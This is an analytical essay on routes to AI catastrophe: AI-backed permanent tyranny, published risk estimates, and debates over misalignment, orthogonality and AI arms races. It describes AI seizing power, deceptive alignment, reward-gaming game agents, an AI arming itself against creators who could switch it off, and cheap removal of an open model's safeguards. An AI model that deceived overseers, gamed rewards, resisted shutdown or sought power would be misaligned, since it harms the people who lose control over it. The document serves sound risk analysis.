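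AI could keep a dictatorship from ending through foreign invasion, its founder's death or revolt. A regime that used AI to take over the world would have no foreign army to fear. AI officials could keep following the founder's instructions after the founder died. AI could also find opponents before they organized, and robots would refuse orders to shoot only if their designers had allowed them to refuse.

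Some of the technology already exists. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* describes states using facial recognition, voice recognition and crime-prediction software, and cites a 2018 finding by the AI Now Institute that AI surveillance had expanded immensely in the United States, China and many other countries. These systems make repression easier, but governments still need large numbers of police, soldiers and engineers, who can change sides.

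Permanent rule would be very hard to achieve. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year would last 100 years on average. To last a million years on average, it would have to reduce its total yearly risk to one in a million, including the risk from coups, software failures, natural disasters and changes of heart. It would also have to stop anyone, anywhere, from building an AI that could challenge its own.

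Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AGI could make such stability technically possible. A regime could store a detailed record of its values digitally, keep copies in many places, and have AI systems check one another for errors. This could prevent the changes that occur when people forget or reinterpret their founders' wishes. It would require AI that reliably does what the regime wants for an extremely long time, which nobody yet knows how to build. If the AI's goals drifted, the tyranny might end, but possibly through an AI takeover.

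A ruler would also have to choose to make the regime permanent. If the AI obeyed whoever was in charge, a later ruler could order it to hold elections. To prevent this, the founder would have to bind all future rulers, including himself, and many dictators might not want to give up that much control.

Permanent tyranny might develop gradually, without a coup or an arms race. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes governments introducing surveillance that they need to stop people from misusing dangerous AI, then gradually using it for other purposes. The threat of engineered pandemics could make such surveillance popular. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly think that people could lose control of their future by gradually becoming dependent on AI, even while they remained prosperous. For that to happen, people would have to let AI make important decisions and also lose any realistic way to take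 those decisions back.

### Estimates by cause

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* explains that his definition of existential catastrophe includes dystopias and collapses that cannot be undone. He thinks his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

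In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, estimated risks up to 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table gives the median estimates, with experts' estimates limited to their own fields.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe | Experts: catastrophe | Experts: extinction | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction |
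|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 8% | 0.55% | 4% | 0.07% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 3% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| AI (for Ord, unaligned AI) | 10% | 12% | 3% | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| All causes | 17% | 20% | 6% | 9% | 1% |

Dividing the forecast chance of extinction by the forecast chance of catastrophe gives a crude estimate of how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. For the experts, the ratio is about 7% for nuclear war, 25% for AI and 33% for engineered pathogens. For the superforecasters, it is about 2% for nuclear war, 18% for AI and 1% for engineered pathogens. Both groups thus thought a nuclear catastrophe would very probably leave survivors. If a race for AGI raised the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 5 percentage points, these ratios imply that the chance of extinction would rise by 0.1 to 0.35 points.

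A larger survey in 2023 asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Vermeer, whose RAND team declined to produce a probability, writes in Scientific American that forecasters often put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0% and 10%. The estimates from Ord, the tournament and the survey all predate the AI systems of 2026.

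There is even less evidence on how likely permanent tyranny is. In 2008, Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within the next 1,000 years and lasting at least another 1,000. He did not consider anything like today's AI, and his guess covers a period ten times as long as Ord's.

Numbers from different sources shouldn't be added together, because Ord's figures include dystopias and the tournament's don't. Adding causes within one source is also risky, because the categories overlap. An AI-designed plague could count under AI or pathogens, and a nuclear war over AGI could count under AI or nuclear war. Even if the causes were separate, humanity can go extinct only once, so the sum would overstate the total risk. The human-made risks in Ord's full list add up to about 19%, which is more than his total.

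None of the rows measures any one of the four routes. Ord's 10% estimate is for unaligned AI, so it excludes a malevolent AI that does what its maker wants. An AI race has no row because the other rows already include the harm it would cause.

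## Why studies of superintelligence set these routes aside

People who estimate the danger from AI often give a single number, usually called "p(doom)", for everything that could go wrong. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the term to mean human extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Most philosophical work on superintelligence focuses more narrowly on an AI that escapes human control and pursues its own goals, and gives much less space to war, malice and competition between developers.

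### Reasons for concentrating on loss of control

Vold and Harris spend most of their chapter on the control problem because they think it is new to AI. Arms races and weaponization have more in common with the dangers of older technologies, such as nuclear weapons, which researchers had already studied. Vold and Harris still call these two concerns "equally important".

Studies of superintelligence can reasonably leave these routes to other fields and focus on control. Research on nuclear deterrence already explains why a frightened government might attack, but earlier technologies gave people little reason to ask how to control something more intelligent than themselves. That research is a weaker reason to set aside attacks on AGI projects, which are harder to measure and destroy than missile programmes.

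In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini consider only risk that is "intrinsic to certain kinds of AI systems". They leave out human error and malicious misuse, but say they are not claiming that those risks are smaller. They also observe that philosophers have shaped the debate about AI from the start because it depends on questions in decision theory, ethics and the philosophy of mind. Philosophers' role in the research therefore partly explains its narrow focus.

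People with other expertise do examine these routes. The security scholars in the Perry World House collection ask whether the greatest risks come from the uncertain period before AGI or from the race itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk studied misuse separately and ranked war as the biggest threat among the kinds it considered. The study did not set out to compare war with misalignment, so its ranking does not show that war is the bigger threat.

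Bales and colleagues still rely partly on human failings in their argument. They have to explain why anyone would release an AI that might cause a catastrophe, and they give three reasons. Some people may not take the danger seriously. Competition between companies or governments may lead them to pay too little attention to safety. A system may also appear safe during development and become dangerous after release, which researchers call deceptive alignment. The first two reasons involve the kinds of human failing that a study of intrinsic risk was supposed to leave out. Only the third could easily lead a careful developer with no rivals to release a dangerous system.

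### A danger that needs no malice or haste

There is also a logical reason to set the other routes aside. Neither Vold and Harris nor Bales and colleagues state it in full, so what follows is a reconstruction:

1. Suppose that the people building a superintelligence mean well, have no rivals, and are safe from thieves and foreign attack.
2. They might still fail to give it the goals they intended, and might not notice the failure.
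3. A superintelligence with other goals would probably seek power and take control away from people.
4. A catastrophe could therefore happen even in these favourable conditions, so preventing malice, war and races would not be enough to make superintelligence safe.

Bales and colleagues come closest to this argument when they say that well-meaning developers and regulators may lack the tools to prevent a catastrophe if misaligned behaviour is hard to foresee. They give two examples of how such behaviour arises. In one, developers wanted an AI to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for scoring points, so it steered in circles collecting points instead of racing. In the other, an AI learned to collect shields in a game with monsters and kept collecting them after the monsters were gone.

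These mistakes required neither malice nor haste, but the researchers could see what had gone wrong, and no harm resulted. The examples are good evidence that training can produce the wrong goal, but much weaker evidence that patient developers would fail to notice a wrong goal in a more powerful system. Developers with no rivals could test for decades, so the argument works only if the tests miss the fault or well-meaning people stop testing too soon.

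Setting these routes aside makes the argument harder to dismiss. Someone who thinks that good security and responsible companies would make superintelligence safe has to explain how those companies would solve the technical problem. If superintelligence would be catastrophic even under those conditions, there is no need to examine worse ones. But even if it would be safe under those conditions, weaponization, malevolent design, strikes on AGI projects or an arms race might still lead to catastrophe.

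The argument gives a minimum for the risk. If the chance of catastrophe in ideal conditions is a, and malice, war and haste can only add to it, the total chance is at least a. If a is 90%, the other dangers can add at most 10 percentage points, so it makes sense to concentrate on misalignment. If a is 5%, they could add up to 95 points, and the argument doesn't establish how much they do add. Leaving malice and races out of an argument to simplify it is not evidence that they are unlikely.

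This may be one reason people who are very pessimistic about misalignment pay less attention to the other routes. According to Axios, Roman Yampolskiy has put p(doom) at 99.99%, which leaves almost no probability for any other outcome, though he has also written a good deal about malevolent AI. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom from AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who agrees with LeCun has more reason to ask whether AI could help start a nuclear war.

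Even the minimum is not certain, because conflict could make a misaligned superintelligence less likely. A war might destroy the chip factories before anyone built such a system, and rival companies might expose each other's mistakes.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do not consider whether AI would destroy humanity with military weapons, a virus or gradual economic displacement. They ask how humanity could survive, and find four ways: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban its development, powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each had a 50% chance of saving humanity after the ones before it had failed, the chance of destruction would be one in sixteen, or about 6%.

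Competition comes up again when they discuss a ban, which they think would be hard to achieve because the whole world would have to agree to it, while every country and company would want the benefits of advanced AI. In their framework, the race can therefore make destruction more likely without being one of the ways humanity is destroyed.

### If the superintelligence argument is wrong

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reject the standard superintelligence argument but still think AI could do enormous harm. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

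Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and see it in a wider context. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. An AI with general intelligence could ask whether its goal was worth pursuing, while one with only instrumental intelligence might never look beyond its task, just as a chess program represents nothing outside the chessboard.

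Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, much stronger version of AlphaGo. People who fear superintelligence suppose this system could realize that it cannot win at Go if somebody turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough. He agrees that a superintelligence could think about its goals, but says it would normally judge any change by the goals it already had. An AI whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible might consider switching to protecting ecosystems. It would compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and would usually keep the goal it had.

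A paperclip maximizer might change its goal in unusual circumstances. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to smash the paperclip maximizer, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maximizer accepts because this leads to more paperclips.

Häggström concedes that his reply might fail if three controversial philosophical claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them makes the agent act on them. He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out. If the chance of catastrophe were 12% when any of the claims is false and zero when all are true, a one-in-four chance that all are true would lower the overall risk to 9%. Even if all three were true, the danger might not fall to zero, because objective morality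 could favour replacing humans with something else. Häggström's own estimate of existential risk from AI over the next century is around 10%.

Häggström's argument is stronger than Müller and Cannon's. Müller and Cannon are right that people sometimes revise their goals after thinking about them, but it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would revise a harmful goal. Bales and colleagues point out that people have threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals in this way.

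But the four routes do not depend on who is right. Müller and Cannon also conclude that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage "if designed or used badly", and that this may be a catastrophic risk. A program that designs a pathogen does not need to evaluate its task, because the person using it can decide how to use the result. If Müller and Cannon are right, a malevolent superintelligence might decide against its maker's plan, but a less capable weapon would still do what it was built to do.

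| If this assumption is false | Effect on the superintelligence argument | Effect on the four routes |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence can have almost any goal | It fails | Weapons, attacks and races remain; a malevolent superintelligence might abandon its goal |
| Seeking power helps to achieve most goals | It becomes much weaker | Little, since a malevolent designer could make power the AI's main goal |
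| AI will choose to improve itself rapidly | A sudden takeover becomes less likely | Weapons remain; governments might still attack if they expected a sudden leap |

Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, challenges the assumption in the last row. He argues that an AI would have reason to fear a more capable successor, for much the same reasons that people fear AI more capable than themselves. If he is right, he says, regulators should focus more on other risks. His argument is less reassuring about self-improvement directed by people, because developers already use AI agents to help build new models and will probably continue whether or not the agents would choose to do it.

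### Whether the dangers can be separated

Although the routes are easy to define separately, their causes are much harder to separate. Most race models, for example, assume that a developer in a hurry will spend less on safety, which makes misalignment more likely.

Suppose the chance of a misaligned takeover is 10% with a race and 4% without one. Ending the race would remove 6 percentage points of risk, while solving alignment completely would remove all 10. These add up to 16 points, more than the total risk, because solving alignment would also prevent the catastrophes that ending the race would prevent. There is therefore no single way to divide the risk between racing and misalignment.

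In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen diagram many ways that AI that already exists, or soon could, might raise the risk from other causes. Besides making war and careless development more likely, rivalry between states could leave governments with less money and attention for other dangers.

Some of the connections have nothing to do with war. Recommendation systems on social media can spread false information about a disease, and people who believe it may refuse vaccines or ignore a quarantine. Political polarization can stop a legislature from passing laws on any existential risk. Neither example requires AGI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate how strong the connections are, and they leave out most of the ways AI could make people safer. Their diagram is therefore a reason to consider the dangers together,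 but it cannot show which matters most.

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a superintelligence might itself create a military danger. An AI with goals that cover the whole world would have to prevent others from interfering with them. It might come into conflict with its creators, who could turn it off, and with governments, other teams of developers and other AI systems, so it would want the means to defeat them. Even a benevolent AI would want these means, since it might think it had to protect everyone from worse systems. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to communism, which promised to improve working people's lives but contributed to the Cold War and the threat of nuclear destruction.

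They also explain why other researchers have neglected this possibility. Many assume that the first superintelligence would be far enough ahead to defeat its rivals with almost no violence, or at least that it would use its weapons carefully. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that an AI might start to arm itself before it was superintelligent, when it would still make mistakes, and that it might face an AI of similar strength.

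The first AI would be more likely to face an equal if developers were close together. If 1,000 teams built such an AI at random times over the same year, the first two would arrive about nine hours apart on average. Turchin and Denkenberger use this example but admit that most AI teams are not trying to build AGI. With ten teams, the average gap would be about a month. Even a short lead might be decisive if the first AI improved quickly enough.

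The conclusion that AI would seek military power depends partly on a broad definition of military instruments. Turchin and Denkenberger include anything that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, which covers erasing a rival company's hard drives as well as building nuclear weapons. They also cite research suggesting that an AI would cooperate as long as it gained more from trade than from force. Still, a superintelligence that expected resistance would have a reason to obtain weapons, and a country that had already connected AI to its armed forces would make them easier to obtain.

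Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, distinguish two kinds of war involving artificial superintelligence (ASI). In "ASI-enabled" warfare, a state uses the system to try to dominate the world. In "ASI-directed" warfare, the system fights to dominate the world for itself. By the usual classification, the first is misuse and the second is misalignment.

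One kind of war could turn into the other, as Draper (2020) states explicitly in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, an earlier draft. For example, a government might start a war and give a superintelligence control of drones, factories and communications because people were too slow to direct them. If the system had hidden goals, it could then pursue them, and its commanders might not notice until they tried to stop the war. This would be both misuse and misalignment, since explaining it would require both the government's reason for arming the system and the failure of alignment.

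### When knowledge itself is dangerous

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the power superintelligence would provide is a more basic danger than misalignment, whether people or an uncontrolled AI used that power. He does not deny that an AI could escape control, but he thinks that concentrating on this possibility has led people who find it implausible to dismiss existential risk from AI altogether.

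He starts from the fact that the same knowledge can be both useful and dangerous. Quantum mechanics helped people develop semiconductors and modern medicine, but also nuclear weapons. Some future discovery might be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity. Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis is that such technologies exist. Superintelligence might discover one centuries sooner than people would have, or one that people would never have found.

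An aligned AI might refuse to help anyone use such a discovery, but Nielsen does not expect every AI to refuse. Armies may not accept restrictions on what their systems can tell them, and some open-source developers object to restrictions on principle. People can also remove safeguards. Nielsen cites research by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars making an open model much more helpful with dangerous biology.

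Nielsen therefore thinks much alignment research could be counterproductive. It reduces the risk of losing control, but it also makes AI easier to sell, which brings dangerous capabilities closer without making the world better able to withstand them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment can make misuse easier. Nielsen goes further by also objecting that it speeds up progress.

The reply Nielsen takes most seriously is that people will deal with new dangers as they always have. They can restrict the equipment used to make viruses, investigate suspicious groups, and use superintelligence for defence. He agrees that this approach has worked for thousands of inventions and will work for a while longer. But he doubts institutions could keep up with a sudden jump in capability, and points out that a simple weapon can be very hard to defend against.

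There may also be no recipe for ruin. Nielsen admits that he cannot prove one exists, and says a correspondent he greatly respects considers it extremely unlikely. His own examples leave room for doubt. Ted Taylor, who designed American nuclear weapons, believed there was a very simple way to make a nuclear bomb, and at least two people later produced plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody built one, perhaps because the nuclear material was hard to get. Scientists working towards mirror bacteria, organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, publicly abandoned the work after concluding that it might cause mass extinction. Something other than ignorance protected people in both cases, but neither protection would be as strong against a superintelligence that could act in the physical world for anyone who asked.

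Another reply is that the defence Nielsen wants may depend on alignment. People could not safely ask a superintelligence to develop vaccines or protect computer networks without knowing what it was trying to do.

Even if alignment research makes misuse more likely, it could still be worthwhile. Suppose that without it there is a 20% chance of losing control and, independently, a 5% chance that someone finds and uses a recipe for ruin. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 24%. If alignment research halved the first risk to 10%, it would lower the total risk unless it raised the second above about 15.6%, more than three times its original level. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely and recipes for ruin are common could reach the opposite conclusion.

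Nielsen is therefore more convincing when he argues that alignment is not enough than when he suggests that it does more harm than good. He wants more work on kinds of safety that companies have little commercial reason to provide, such as preventing the spread of dangerous technologies. People could do this work alongside alignment research, though the two would compete for some of the same money and staff.

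### One careful project or several competitors

The choice of which dangers to study can also affect policy. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments will not let machines decide to launch nuclear weapons, but that AI could make people more likely to start a nuclear war through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. If that is right, a ban on launches by AI would address the less likely danger but not the others.

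A harder case is that of a government choosing whether to leave AGI to several competing companies or merge them into one national project. If loss of control is the only danger, the national project looks attractive. Its staff would have no domestic competitors, could share everything they learned about safety, and could delay a release without losing customers. The government would be trying to create something like the ideal conditions in the argument for misalignment risk.

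The other routes make the project look worse. A foreign government might see it as a bid for domination. Carayannis and Draper (2023), in *The challenge of advanced cyberwar and the place of cyberpeace*, expect states to interfere with a superintelligence's principles, so a Chinese system might have very different principles from an American or Russian one. They warn that one country could launch a preventive attack to stop another from creating a superintelligence. The leaders of a national project could also use the AI to seize power, and no other company in the country would have a comparable system to resist them with.

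The table compares the two policies using invented figures. Under its assumptions, the national project raises the chance of nuclear war over AGI from 5% to 20%, one in twenty such wars becomes an existential catastrophe, and the three dangers are independent.

| Existential catastrophe from | Competing companies | One national project |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10% | 6% |
| Permanent seizure of power | 2% | 6% |
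| Nuclear war over AGI | 0.25% | 1% |
| At least one of these | 12.0% | 12.5% |

The national project is the better choice on the first row alone, but the competing companies are narrowly better when all three rows are considered. The result depends mostly on the chance that someone seizes power. If strong checks on the project kept that chance below about 5.5%, the project would again be the better choice. The extra risk of war makes little difference to the last row, because most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. But a policy that made nuclear war 15 percentage points more likely could kill hundreds of millions of people, and a government would have to count those deaths even if humanity recovered.

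The comparison also suggests policies that an analysis of misalignment alone might miss. A government could invite foreign inspectors into the project, share control with rival countries, or require several independent groups to approve any military use. An international project would give foreign governments less reason to attack, though its managers would still need supervision. Carayannis and Draper note that in 2014 Bostrom raised the possibility of a treaty to deal with this problem. If loss of control were the only danger, it would matter much less which government owned the project or who could give it orders, as long as the staff were equally careful.
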